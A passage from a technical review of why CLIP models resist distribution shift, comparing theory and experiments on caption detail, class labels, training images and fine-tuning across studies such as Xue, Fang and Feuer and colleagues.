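$$\text{similarity} \approx \sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}\,u_i\,v_j$$

up to a constant factor. C_ij is the covariance, across the training pairs, between feature i in the image and feature j in its caption, and the whole table of these numbers is the cross-covariance matrix.

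If a prompt contains only the cow feature, an image's similarity to it is the sum of two products. The first is the image's cow feature times the covariance between cows in images and "cow" in captions. The second is the image's grass feature times the covariance between grass in images and "cow" in captions. This second covariance is positive whenever cows usually stand on grass, even if no caption mentions grass. The similarity in a linear model of this kind therefore always depends on grass to some extent, and the model's robustness depends on the ratio of the two covariances.

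### Contrast within a class

Cows vary a lot in shape, colour and pose, while grass looks much the same across photos. To model this, Xue and colleagues use two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, which could stand for cows and camels. The core feature is normally distributed around y with variance σ²_core. The spurious feature is normally distributed around a with a much smaller variance σ²_spu, where a is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In the training data, a equals y with probability p, which is close to 1. In the real world, a is independent of y.

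If the captions state both features exactly, the covariances are

$$C_{\text{core,core}} = 1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2, \qquad C_{\text{spu,core}} = C_{\text{core,spu}} = 2p-1, \qquad C_{\text{spu,spu}} = 1+\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2$$

where the first subscript refers to the image and the second to the caption. In the covariance of the core feature, the 1 comes from the difference between cows and camels, and σ²_core comes from the differences among cows and among camels. The prompt for each class is the real-world average of that class, so its core feature is +1 or −1 and its spurious feature is zero. The model chooses "cow" when

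$$(1+\sigma_{\text{core}}^2)\,z_{\text{core}} + (2p-1)\,z_{\text{spu}} > 0$$

If the core variance is 1, p is very close to 1 and the spurious variance is negligible, the weights are 2 and 1. A cow on sand has a core feature of 1 + ζ, where ζ is a standard normal variable, and a spurious feature of −1. Its score is 2(1 + ζ) − 1 = 1 + 2ζ, which is positive when ζ exceeds −0.5, so the model classifies it correctly 69% of the time. A cow on grass scores 3 + 2ζ, and the model classifies it correctly 93% of the time. On test data where half the animals stand on the unusual ground, accuracy is about 81%. A perfect model would reach only 84%, because some of the cows look more like camels.

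If the captions instead say only "cow" or "camel", the caption's core feature is always +1 or −1, so its covariance with the image's core feature falls from 2 to 1. The weight on the ground stays at 1. A cow on sand then scores (1 + ζ) − 1 = ζ, which is positive half the time, so accuracy on such images drops from 69% to 50%, which is chance.

In the general case, a caption includes the animal's individual appearance with probability π_core. The core weight is then 1 + π_core σ²_core, according to both the definition of the captions and the proof in Xue and colleagues' appendix. Their printed theorem has π_core squared, which appears to be a mistake. The two formulas give the same accuracies when π_core is 0 or 1, and under both, accuracy on the unusual images rises with π_core. Describing the exact shade of the grass doesn't affect accuracy, because it changes neither of the two weights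 that the prompt uses.

Detailed captions help because a model can use grass to predict the word "cow" but not to work out which cow a caption describes. If a batch contains captions about a shaggy brown cow and a black-and-white calf, and both animals stand on grass, the model has to use the animals' appearance to match each image to its caption.

This depends on the loss comparing an image with captions from its own class. In the example, about half of the mismatched captions for a cow image describe other cows. Training only on these mismatches would give weights of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the ground, since the ground doesn't help tell one cow from another. Training only on the mismatches with camels would give weights of 3 and 2. Using both gives the average, 2 and 1. When every cow has the caption "cow", the mismatches within the class contribute nothing, because the wrong captions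 are identical to the right one.

The table gives the accuracies in this example. The values for contrastive training follow from the formulas above, and those for the supervised classifier come from Xue and colleagues' bounds.

| Training | Weights on core and spurious features | Accuracy on usual ground | Accuracy on unusual ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, detailed captions | 2 and 1 | 93% | 69% |
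| Contrastive, detailed captions, no mismatches within a class | 3 and 2 | 95% | 63% |
| Contrastive, captions without detail about the animal | 1 and 1 | 98% | 50% |
| Supervised classifier on labels | Spurious more than 1.5 times core | At least 99% | At most 33% |

Detailed captions therefore make the model somewhat less accurate on images like the training data, but more accurate on images where the spurious correlation doesn't hold. They improve robustness rather than general accuracy.

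Xue and colleagues take the supervised result from a theorem in earlier work by Sagawa and colleagues. The theorem concerns a linear classifier with many more input dimensions than training images, which can fit every training image by using the noise in it. Training favours small weights, and memorising an image through its noise requires extra weight. A classifier that relies on the ground has to memorise only the few animals on unusual ground, while one that relies on the core feature would have to memorise about 16% of all images. The theorem requires the correlation to hold in at least 99.95% of the training data, a condition that the formula for contrastive training does not need.

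As in the earlier discussion of the theorem by Cai and colleagues, an encoder can use grass as evidence of a cow even if no caption mentions grass. Adding detail about the cow to the captions would help, but removing the word "grass" wouldn't fix the problem.

### Sharing features between classes

Captions for photos of one class can also correct a model's mistake about another. If every photo in the class "tree" shows green leaves, a model can't learn from that class alone to distinguish being a tree from being green. But trees also appear in the background of photos of wolves and ski resorts, often without leaves. A supervised classifier gets only the label "wolf" for a wolf photo, and the tree doesn't help it predict that label. A caption such as "a wolf in front of a bare tree" pairs the word "tree" with a tree that isn't green.

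Xue and colleagues model this case with m core features, each paired with a spurious feature. Each core feature defines two classes, one where its value is +1 and one where it is −1, for 2m classes in all. In training images of those two classes, the spurious feature has size α and always has the same sign as the core feature. In the real world, its sign is random. Both features also appear in images of all the other classes, where they are weaker by a factor β and their signs are independent of each other. A caption always mentions the core feature of its image's class and mentions each of the remaining features with probability π.

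An image's similarity to a class prompt then depends on two weights, which up to a common factor are

$$w_{\text{core}} = 1 + \pi(m-1)\beta^2, \qquad w_{\text{spu}} = \alpha$$

Each mention of a tree in another class increases the weight on trees. On average, it doesn't change the weight on green, because trees in those classes are green only half the time, so the positive and negative products cancel.

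Xue and colleagues proved that accuracy on real-world data is 100% if π is above the threshold

$$\tilde{\pi} = \frac{(1+\beta)\alpha^2 - 1 + \beta}{(1-\beta)\beta^2(m-1)}$$

and at most 50% if π is below it. With α = 2, β = 0.5 and m = 101, the numerator is 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 5.5 and the denominator is 0.5 × 0.25 × 100 = 12.5, so the threshold is 0.44. Captions have to mention at least 44% of the features that don't define the image's class.

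At exactly this value, the core weight is 12. If an image's spurious feature has the wrong sign, as with a bare tree, its similarity to the right prompt is 12 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 8. Some background feature will be present at half strength with a matching spurious feature, and the image's similarity to that background feature's prompt is 12 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 8, so the two prompts tie. If captions mention everything, the core weight is 26, so the right prompt scores 22 and the background prompt scores 15. If captions mention only the class, the core weight is 1. The right prompt scores −3 and the opposite class scores +3, so the model gets every such image wrong.

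Accuracy jumps from 50% to 100% because the features in this model take only a few exact values and carry no noise. With real images, one would expect accuracy to improve gradually. The formula also shows that detailed captions are not always enough. With the same α and β, even captions that mention everything succeed only if m is at least 46 (92 classes). If the spurious feature is three times as strong as the core feature instead of twice, the threshold for m = 101 rises to 1.04, which even captions that mention everything cannot reach.

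The comparison with supervised learning requires more extreme numbers, because Xue and colleagues' bound on the supervised classifier is uninformative for α = 2 and β = 0.5. For α = 10 and β = 1/3, they prove that a supervised classifier gets at most 60% accuracy on real-world data. With these values, contrastive training needs about 1,800 core features, or 3,600 classes, to reach 100%.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) provides related evidence from controlled experiments on images. CLIP handled new combinations of class and visual domain better when the model shared more features between domains. The experiments varied the domains in the training data, so they support the general idea that shared features help but don't test whether captions have to name those features.

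### Experiments with digits and photographs

Xue and colleagues first tested the theory on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The task was to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They coloured the backgrounds so that 99.5% of the training images of 0 to 4 had one of three shades of blue and 99.5% of the training images of 5 to 9 had one of three shades of red. In the test images, the colours were random.

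Each caption was a vector of 200 numbers, with one number for the digit, another for the colour, and a little noise added to all 200. A detailed caption gave the value for the exact digit or shade, while a vague one gave only the average value for its group, which was low digits, high digits, blues or reds. The team could therefore vary how often captions specified the digit separately from how often they specified the shade. The image encoder was a small convolutional network, so this test went beyond linear image encoders.

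Contrastive training was more accurate on the test images than supervised training when captions usually specified the digit. Its accuracy fell considerably as captions specified the digit less often, while the detail about colour made very little difference. Both results match the theory. The supervised network was the most accurate on images with the usual colours, so contrastive training did not simply produce a better classifier.

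The tests on photographs used COCO and Conceptual Captions. From Conceptual Captions, the team took images that a machine had assigned to an ImageNet class with a confidence of at least 0.6, and kept classes with between 100 and 10,000 images. This left 296,801 images in 316 classes. The team trained small three-layer networks on top of the original CLIP's frozen encoders, using either CLIP's loss with the captions or an ordinary classification loss with the labels. Like Taori and colleagues, they varied the networks' width, from 16 to 8,192 units, to get models of different accuracy. They then plotted accuracy on held-out images from the training dataset against average accuracy on six ImageNet test sets. One of the six was standard ImageNet, which counts as shifted for a model trained on COCO.

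For a given standard accuracy, the networks trained on captions did better on the shifted sets. But they had lower standard accuracy than the supervised networks, so the two groups had roughly similar accuracy on the shifted sets. The captions thus improved effective robustness without clearly producing a more useful classifier. Xue and colleagues expect a larger advantage with more training data, but they didn't test this in these experiments.

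Robustness fell when the team replaced each caption with the image's class label. This is the study's most direct evidence on captions, since the images and CLIP's loss stayed the same. On Conceptual Captions, the team also trained networks of the same kind with supervised contrastive learning and with SimCLR, and added a classifier trained on labels. Both methods gave almost the same robustness as ordinary supervised training, and CLIP's loss with captions gave higher robustness than all three.

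Xue and colleagues tested contrast within a class by removing from CLIP's loss the mismatched pairs whose image and caption came from the same class. This also lowered robustness. For this test they trained whole models from scratch on between 25% and 100% of each dataset, because the effect had not been evident in the three-layer networks. They suggest that those small networks lacked the capacity to respond to the change in the loss.

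All the other comparisons on photographs use CLIP's original encoders, which had already learned from captions. These encoders were frozen, so the available visual details were fixed before the experiments began, and the captions and labels affected only the layers on top. The results show that caption detail can influence how a model uses existing features, but they are weaker evidence about how an encoder learns those features. They also can't settle the disagreement with Fang and colleagues, whose experiments led them to attribute CLIP's robustness almost entirely to its training images.

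### Assumptions and later theory

In their theory, Xue and colleagues define the prompt for "cow" as the average cow in the real world, so it contains no trace of grass. This assumption is favourable because a real text encoder learns the word from captions in which cows and grass appear together. If the prompt in the two-class example were the average cow in the training data, the weights would be 3 and 2, and accuracy on cows on sand would fall from 69% to 63%, even with fully detailed captions.

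The simplified loss also gives less weight to contrast within a class as the number of classes grows. With two equally common classes, half of the mismatched captions come from the same class as the image, but with 1,000 such classes, only about one in 1,000 does. CLIP's actual loss probably partly offsets this, because it pushes hardest against the wrong captions closest to the right one, and these often describe the same kind of object.

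*UniCon* (2026) later extended the link between contrastive training and covariance from linear to nonlinear encoders. It uses kernels, which measure similarity between inputs after a nonlinear transformation. This result concerns the solution of the loss, so a result about grass and cows would still need a model of how the two occur together. *Theoretical Guarantees and Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning* analyses the training of two nonlinear encoders when some captions don't match their images. These mismatched pairs lead to mixed representations and worse generalisation, while recaptioning and filtering produce purer features. By this account, added detail should help only if it is true of the image.

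Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) disagree with Xue and colleagues. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, they argue on theoretical grounds that the CLIP objective cannot offer additional robustness, and they support this with tests on animals in unusual surroundings. *From What to How* (2025), by contrast, found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. The theories in *A Sober Look* and Xue and colleagues' paper may be closer than they seem, because Xue and colleagues' own formulas give accuracy no better than chance on cows on sand when captions leave out how individual cows look, as many web captions do.

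Related evidence comes from training data in which some classes are much more common than others. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) varied the text for a set of ImageNet photos from bare class templates to combinations of several kinds of natural text. More descriptive text made CLIP's predictions depend less on how common each class was. But CLIP models trained on templates were also less biased towards common classes than supervised models, so part of CLIP's advantage did not come from descriptive text.

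Training also has to make the encoders use the details in a caption. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) added artificial cues to both images and captions, and the models mainly learned those cues at the expense of other information that the image and caption shared. In the simplified loss, every feature keeps a weight in proportion to its covariance, but CLIP's loss stops pushing the encoders to learn more features once any cue is enough to match images with captions. A caption can therefore describe the cow in full, and the encoder may still ignore most of the description.

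*SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP performed worse when more detailed machine-written captions replaced all the original ones, and suggests that the added complexity makes contrastive learning harder. To address this, it keeps the contrastive loss and adds a layer that predicts the caption's content from the image features, so that the image encoder learns from the text directly as well as by matching images to captions.

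## Class labels and captions compared on the same images

Separating the effect of captions on robustness from that of the images requires training one model on captions and another on class labels, with the same images. Fang and colleagues did this in 2022 and considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the prompts at test time and the contrastive loss. They concluded that the kind of images accounted for nearly all of it. In their view, captions help only indirectly, because captioned images don't need consistent labels and so a varied set is easier to collect.

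### ImageNet-Captions

No existing dataset had both class labels and original web text for ImageNet-like images, so Fang and colleagues made one. Much of ImageNet comes from Flickr, but the standard release contains no text. A larger release from 2011 lists a web address for each of its 14.2 million images. The team selected the 642,147 Flickr images in the ImageNet benchmark's 1,000 classes and retrieved each photo's title, description and tags from Flickr. They then removed images that were not in the 2012 training set or whose text contained profanity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, contains 463,622 ImageNet photos with their original Flickr text.

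The class name appears in the text for 94% of the images. Tags contain it most often (74% of images), followed by titles (52%) and descriptions (29%). The median text is 17 words long, and about 90% of the texts are in English.

The team trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the images and their text, and a classifier with the same kind of encoder on the images and their labels. When trained on all the images, the classifier reached 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet and the CLIP model reached 31.5%. To compare robustness at similar accuracy, one can use classifiers trained on a fraction of the images.

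| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Classifier, 30% of images with labels | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Classifier, 40% of images with labels | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

Based on interpolation between the two classifiers, one with 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet would score about 25.3% on ImageNetV2, 11.9% on ImageNet-R, 4.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 6.9% on ObjectNet. The CLIP model is 1 to 1.5 points below these estimates on the first three and about 2 points above on ObjectNet. CLIP also leads on ObjectNet at lower ImageNet accuracy, where a CLIP model with 23.0% on ImageNet scored 6.6% and a classifier with 22.8% scored 4.4%. All these differences are much smaller than the original CLIP's leads of 40 points on ObjectNet and 51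 on ImageNet-R.

A text encoder trained on fewer than half a million captions may learn too little language for the captions to be useful. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the training with the text encoder from the original CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose to 38.3% when they froze this encoder and to 35.6% when they continued training it. Effective robustness didn't improve in either case.

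### Class names as captions

Replacing each caption with the template "A photo of a {label}" raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5%. Putting the template in front of the original caption raised it to only 34.7%, so the extra text appears to have made ImageNet classification harder to learn.

Templates didn't improve effective robustness. The model trained on them was about 2 points more accurate on ImageNet than the classifier trained on the same images, but less accurate on every shifted set. On ImageNet-R, for example, it scored 17.4% and the classifier 21.5%. When the text contains only the class, CLIP's loss seems no better for robustness than an ordinary classification loss, and may be slightly worse.

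### Labels matched from YFCC captions

Fang and colleagues then ran the opposite test by removing most of the language from YFCC, a dataset on which CLIP does become more robust than ImageNet models. They started with a vision transformer trained with SimCLR on about 15 million of the photos, without text. Next, they searched the photos' titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names and kept the photos whose text matched exactly one class. This left 1.7 million photos, 11% of the total, in 953 classes. They discarded the text and trained the network to predict the matched labels.

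The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model with the same image architecture, trained on all the photos and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Both kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets.

This is good evidence that a model can reach CLIP's robustness on YFCC without a text encoder or full sentences, although the captions still supplied the labels. The stage without text was also essential, because a classifier trained only on the matched photos reached 5.7% at best. The matched classes ranged in size from 1 photo to 280,351. In one comparison, drawing training photos equally from all classes raised ImageNet accuracy from 15.0% to 32.1%.

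### Prompts and the contrastive loss

To see whether prompts explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues ran over a hundred tests with different templates and class names, and also added random words to the prompts. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect.

Random guesses can raise a model's effective robustness while making it a much worse classifier. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fitted a baseline on which a model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet scores 68.8% on ImageNetV2, and one with 40% scores 29.7%. If random guesses replaced half the answers of the model at 80%, its accuracy would fall to about 40% on ImageNet and 34.4% on ImageNetV2. Its effective robustness would rise from zero to 4.7 points.

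Fang and colleagues tested the contrastive loss by evaluating SimCLR and similar image-only methods trained on ImageNet. These methods showed little or no effective robustness. A method that reconstructs hidden parts of images did somewhat better, for reasons that remain unclear, but was still far less robust than CLIP.

### Label errors and missing labels

Wrong labels and images that match no class can both harm a classifier trained on labels matched from captions. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, studied both problems with CaptionNet, a collection of datasets for 100 ImageNet classes. Its core, ImageNet-100, combines photos from ImageNet-Captions with over 50,000 newly labelled ones from Flickr. The other parts come from LAION, YFCC and the human-labelled Flickr photos in OpenImages.

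In a procedure called subset matching, a program labels an image by splitting its caption into words and short phrases and comparing these with a list of terms for each class. If a caption mentions an elephant and a zoo, and both are classes, a strict rule discards the image, a single-class rule uses the first match, and a multi-class rule assigns both labels. The single-class rule generally gave the best balance between correct labels and the number of usable images.

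The human labels for ImageNet-100 made it possible to check the matches. Shifted accuracy in this table and the other CaptionNet results is the average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A.

| Source of labels | Assigned labels that are correct | Images with a correct label | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 100% | 100% | 80.1% | 33.3% |
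| Title, tags and description | 89% | 72% | 65.1% | 24.4% |
| Tags only | 87% | 58% | 60.8% | 22.2% |
| Title only | 94% | 49% | 57.9% | 21.4% |

Titles gave the most accurate labels but the worst classifier, because they provided labels for only about half the images. When Feuer and colleagues controlled for the number of images, a classifier trained on labels from all three kinds of text scored 71.4% and 27.2%. Wrong labels therefore account for about 9 of the 15 points of standard accuracy lost by using matched labels, and missing images account for about 6.

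The kind of labeling error also matters. A large CLIP model assigned labels that were 90% correct, about the same as labels from matching, yet a classifier trained on the CLIP labels scored 77.8% and 31.8%. This may be because CLIP confuses classes that look alike, whereas a word in a caption may be unrelated to what the photo shows.

Matching worked much worse on OpenImages, where it labelled less than 10% of the photos correctly. A classifier learned nothing from these labels, while a CLIP model trained on the same photos and their Flickr text reached about 20% accuracy. Feuer and colleagues suspect that the datasets differ because ImageNet's creators chose the classes first and then looked for photos of them, while OpenImages annotators labelled photos that nobody had selected for particular classes. ImageNet-Captions, where 94% of the texts contain class names, is therefore probably not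 typical of web text.

### The same images with two losses

Feuer and colleagues also used CaptionNet to add the same images to the training sets of a classifier and a CLIP model. The classifier used human labels where they existed and matched labels elsewhere, while the CLIP model used captions. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by shifted accuracy.

| Training images | CLIP model with captions | Classifier with labels |
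|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 57.4%, 21.7% | 80.1%, 33.3% |
| ImageNet-100 and LAION images of the same classes | 58.3%, 31.7% | 81.1%, 43.8% |
| ImageNet-100 and YFCC images of the same classes | 63.7%, 25.4% | 77.3%, 36.1% |
| ImageNet-100 and 2.2 million YFCC images matched to 1,000 classes | 66.8%, 27.2% | 55.3%, 18.1% |

Adding LAION images raised shifted accuracy by about 10 points for both models, but standard accuracy by only about 1 point. Since the gain was almost the same with captions and with labels, most of it probably came from the images. This supports Fang and colleagues' explanation more directly than their own YFCC experiment does, because the two models were trained on the same additional images and neither had a separate image-only stage.

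Captions let a model benefit from images whose matched labels would be too noisy for a classifier, as the last row shows. Most of the additional YFCC images belonged to classes that were not in the test. Adding them improved the CLIP model but made the classifier much worse.

On larger datasets, whether CLIP or the classifier scored higher depended on the source of the images. When both were trained on the same 3.9 million YFCC photos, CLIP scored 23.8% on ImageNet and 12.0% on the shifted sets, and the classifier scored 20.8% and 8.0%. When both were trained on the same 2.4 million images from Conceptual Captions, CLIP scored 18.9% and 15.8%, and the classifier scored 21.1% and 17.0%.

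Feuer and colleagues also report that classifiers trained on LAION were sometimes more robust than CLIP models. In one comparison, the classifier scored 34.2% and 28.6% on the two measures, and the CLIP model scored 35.1% and 25.7%. But the classifier was trained on 8 million images that matched a class name, while the CLIP model was trained on 13.7 million images not selected this way. When both were trained on the same 2.6 million images, the CLIP model scored higher on both measures. The apparent advantage of labels on LAION may therefore come from selecting images by class name.

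Another test removed every word from the ImageNet-100 captions except those in the class names and the prompt. Standard accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6%, and accuracy under distribution shift fell from 21.7% to 17.7%. The removed words had helped the model, but they hardly affected the ratio of shifted to standard accuracy, which stayed near 0.37. This result is consistent with the high accuracy that Fang and colleagues obtained with templates, because a template always contains the correct class, whereas stripping a caption that never named the class leaves little or nothing to learn from.

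### JANuS and the limits of scale

The same research group returned to the question with better-trained models in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced JANuS, which covers 100 classes and has the same four sources as CaptionNet. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet-100 alone scored 87.0% on the standard test and 42.4% on the shifted sets. The corresponding CaptionNet classifier had scored 80.1% and 33.3%, so differences in training can affect results about as much as the differences in data that these studies are meant to measure.

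Adding more varied images raised the classifier's accuracy on the shifted sets to 65.5% with about 1.2 million images and to 70.2% with 2.4 million. A classifier trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet images reached 50.5% on the shifted sets, although its standard accuracy was higher. Training with CLIP's loss gave no robustness advantage at any size of JANuS. The classifier trained on 2.4 million images was about as accurate and robust on the 100 classes as the original CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

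That comparison favours the classifier in one respect, since much of its training set was chosen for captions that name one of the 100 test classes, while CLIP learned from a general collection and can classify many other things. The comparison still shows that a model can become robust on a limited task without learning from full captions.

Feuer and colleagues also compared over 650 existing models. Among those trained on fewer than 400 million images, they found no reliable advantage for models like CLIP on the 1,000 ImageNet classes or on a set of 100 dog breeds. Models like CLIP did have an advantage on the 100 JANuS classes, perhaps because those class names are easier to tell apart. ImageNet has two classes called "missile" and two called "sunglasses", so text prompts cannot be used to distinguish them. There were too few comparable classifiers trained on more than 400 million images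 to separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

Captions may also give little information about fine categories. A CLIP model trained on YFCC scored 74.1% on the 100 varied classes but 8.6% on the dog breeds. When the team removed all captions that contained an ImageNet class name, accuracy fell to about 33% on the varied classes and 3% on the breeds. The remaining captions still helped the model distinguish broad kinds of object, but helped very little with breeds.

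### The number and fineness of classes

Class labels can be coarse or fine, a difference the comparisons so far have not considered. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied the labels used in pretraining and measured robustness after fine-tuning, which is further training on the final task. That task was to identify 182 animal species in photos from automatic wildlife cameras. The standard test used photos from the same cameras as the training photos, and the shifted test used photos from different cameras. The final task always had the same labels, so any difference in robustness came from pretraining.

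In one experiment, ImageNet's 1,000 classes were merged into broader categories while the images stayed the same. Robustness was highest with all 1,000 classes. It fell slightly with 232 classes, stayed at about that level with 85 and 37, and fell again with 17. Even with five classes, the models were considerably more robust than models without pretraining.

With 60,000 images in total, Ramanujan and colleagues found no difference between using four times as many classes and using four times as many images per class, so having fewer classes was not harmful in itself. Merging classes gives the same label to images the model would otherwise have to distinguish, whereas choosing fewer classes leaves the remaining labels just as specific. This fits the earlier discussion of class collapse.

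The subject of the images hardly mattered either. Models first trained only on ImageNet's inanimate objects were about as robust on the animal photos as models first trained on its animals. The number of images mattered more. A first stage with 25,000 images already improved robustness, while one with 5,000 made almost no difference.

This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that training on a random subset of ImageNet leaves effective robustness unchanged, possibly because the two experiments varied different kinds of training data. The ImageNet training images resemble the standard test set. The wildlife experiments varied the number of images only in the first stage, which used a different kind of image from the final task.

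Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models, including the originals and others trained on 15 million images from YFCC or LAION. All were about as robust as expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same standard accuracy. Captions and larger datasets therefore gave no additional effective robustness after fine-tuning on this task. This finding may not extend to other tasks, because the benefit of pretraining varies between them. On a satellite-image benchmark, for example, pretrained models don't show the same gain in effective robustness.

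### Why fine-tuning reduces effective robustness

Fine-tuning can remove much of the robustness that captions or varied images provide. Andreassen and colleagues measured models' accuracy after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Many of the models had been pretrained on JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million labelled images. Their effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning on ImageNet, then declined. By the end, none remained on ImageNetV2, although some did on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Models that started with random weights never showed much effective robustness.

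Accuracy on shifted images can rise while effective robustness disappears. The model in the earlier example scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2, about 6 points above the baseline. If fine-tuning raises these scores to 85% and 75%, it gains 6 points on the shifted images. But an ordinary model with 85% on ImageNet would also score about 75% on ImageNetV2, so the fine-tuned model's effective robustness is now about zero.

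Fine-tuning strengthens any feature that helps classify ImageNet photos, even one that is less useful elsewhere, so accuracy on ImageNet can grow faster than accuracy on shifted images. Andreassen and colleagues suggest that varied early training changes which images are hard for a model, and they found that fine-tuning made their JFT model's predictions more like those of ordinary ImageNet models. At its peak, the model had correctly classified 10% of the images that every ordinary model in their comparison got wrong.

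Forgetting the original task doesn't seem to be the main cause of the loss of effective robustness. In one experiment, a network learned ImageNet and then CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the second stage kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but didn't reduce the loss of effective robustness. Using other class mappings and changing the order of easy and hard images didn't help either. The loss therefore remains partly unexplained.

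Part of CLIP's original lead in effective robustness comes from not having trained on ImageNet, and a model trained on class labels can have the same advantage. Andreassen and colleagues took a classifier trained on JFT labels and matched its classes to ImageNet's, so that they could test it without fine-tuning. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about equal to zero-shot CLIP's, although its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. A CLIP model with a new classification layer trained on ImageNet had almost no effective robustness.

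### Image data and caption detail as joint explanations

Fang and colleagues' results appear to contradict those of Xue and colleagues, whose models became less robust when class labels replaced the captions. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

Xue and colleagues used COCO and Conceptual Captions, whose text is more descriptive than the Flickr text in ImageNet-Captions. A Flickr title such as "SILENT ROCKER" identifies a rocking chair at best, so their theory predicts little benefit from it.

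The training images limit what a model can learn from captions. A model can't learn from captions that a photo and a sketch show the same thing if it never sees a sketch, and ImageNet has very few. The small advantage of captions on ObjectNet, which consists of photos, is consistent with this, though differences in how the two models were trained could also have caused it.

Scale is another difficulty. The CLIP model trained on ImageNet-Captions scored only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, and at such low accuracy a useful change to the model might barely affect the score. Xue and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by starting from the original CLIP's encoders.

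The studies also use different baselines. Fang and colleagues compared captions with labels. Santurkar and colleagues, who found a benefit from descriptive captions, compared CLIP with image-only training and then trained a classifier on each new task. Captions could improve on image-only training without improving on accurate labels.

Varied training images and not being trained on ImageNet can explain most of the original CLIP's lead over ImageNet classifiers, which was tens of points on several test sets. Changing the text while keeping the images fixed has usually had a much smaller effect on effective robustness, though it can still have a large effect on accuracy, as it did with the templates.

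### Controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, an image-only method, from scratch on the same images with the same training settings. The two models were comparably robust, which agrees with Fang and colleagues. CLIP was better at recognising fine-grained categories, by 9.3 points in one comparison. DINO uses no class labels, so this experiment isolates the effect of adding captions but doesn't compare captions with labels.

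Other work suggests that the benefit of text depends on how a model uses it. In one experiment, *SuperCLIP* used short web captions for the contrastive loss and longer machine-written ones for its added classification loss. The model performed well without a carefully tuned mixture of the two kinds of caption. The tests covered zero-shot classification and retrieval, so they don't show a gain in robustness to natural distribution shifts.

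*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) compared labels and captions more directly by fine-tuning CLIP with each on the same ImageNet images, altered by adversarial attacks. Adding class labels to a method that used no text improved zero-shot robustness to attacks, and using captions instead improved it considerably more. However, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to computed changes, such as these attacks, is a poor guide to robustness under natural distribution shifts.

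*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested two ways of adding language to classifiers trained on labels. Training the image features to match a description of each class more reliably improved accuracy on familiar kinds of images and learning from fewer examples. Passing the features through a frozen part of a language model appeared to help more when superficial cues were misleading. A class description is the same for every image in the class, so it lacks the detail about individual objects that matters in Xue and colleagues' theory.

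## Image sources and visual domains

Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness comes from the kind of images in its training data, but they didn't establish which properties of those images mattered. Later studies trained CLIP on image-text pairs from different websites, or retrained it after removing particular images from one large collection. Several of these studies concern visual domains, which are groups of images that share a style, such as photographs, paintings or sketches.

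### Six sources compared

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco et al., 2022) compared six sources of image-text pairs: YFCC, LAION, the larger version of Conceptual Captions, RedCaps (about 12 million posts from 350 hand-picked Reddit forums), WIT (5 million pairs from Wikipedia) and the stock-image company Shutterstock (15.5 million pairs).

Changing the source changes both the images and the text. Shutterstock has many illustrations as well as photos, and its captions often name the medium, as in "Vector hand-drawn eucalyptus plant isolated on a white background". Wikipedia captions tend to give names and dates, such as "Monte Cimone" or "An 1862 greenback five-dollar bill". One Flickr user titled a picture "Cuffless" and added the comment "To link or not to link, that is the question". If a model trained on Shutterstock recognises sketches well, the reason could be the drawings, the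 captions that describe them as drawings, or both, and comparing sources can't establish which.

Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on each source, varying the number of pairs and the length of training to produce models of different accuracy. They then plotted accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy on each shifted test set, and the models from each source formed a line. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources fell on the same line. On the other test sets the lines separated, and the ranking of sources changed from one test to the next. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the other three. Careful editing didn't guarantee robustness, since Wikipedia didn't consistently beat sources with minimal filtering.

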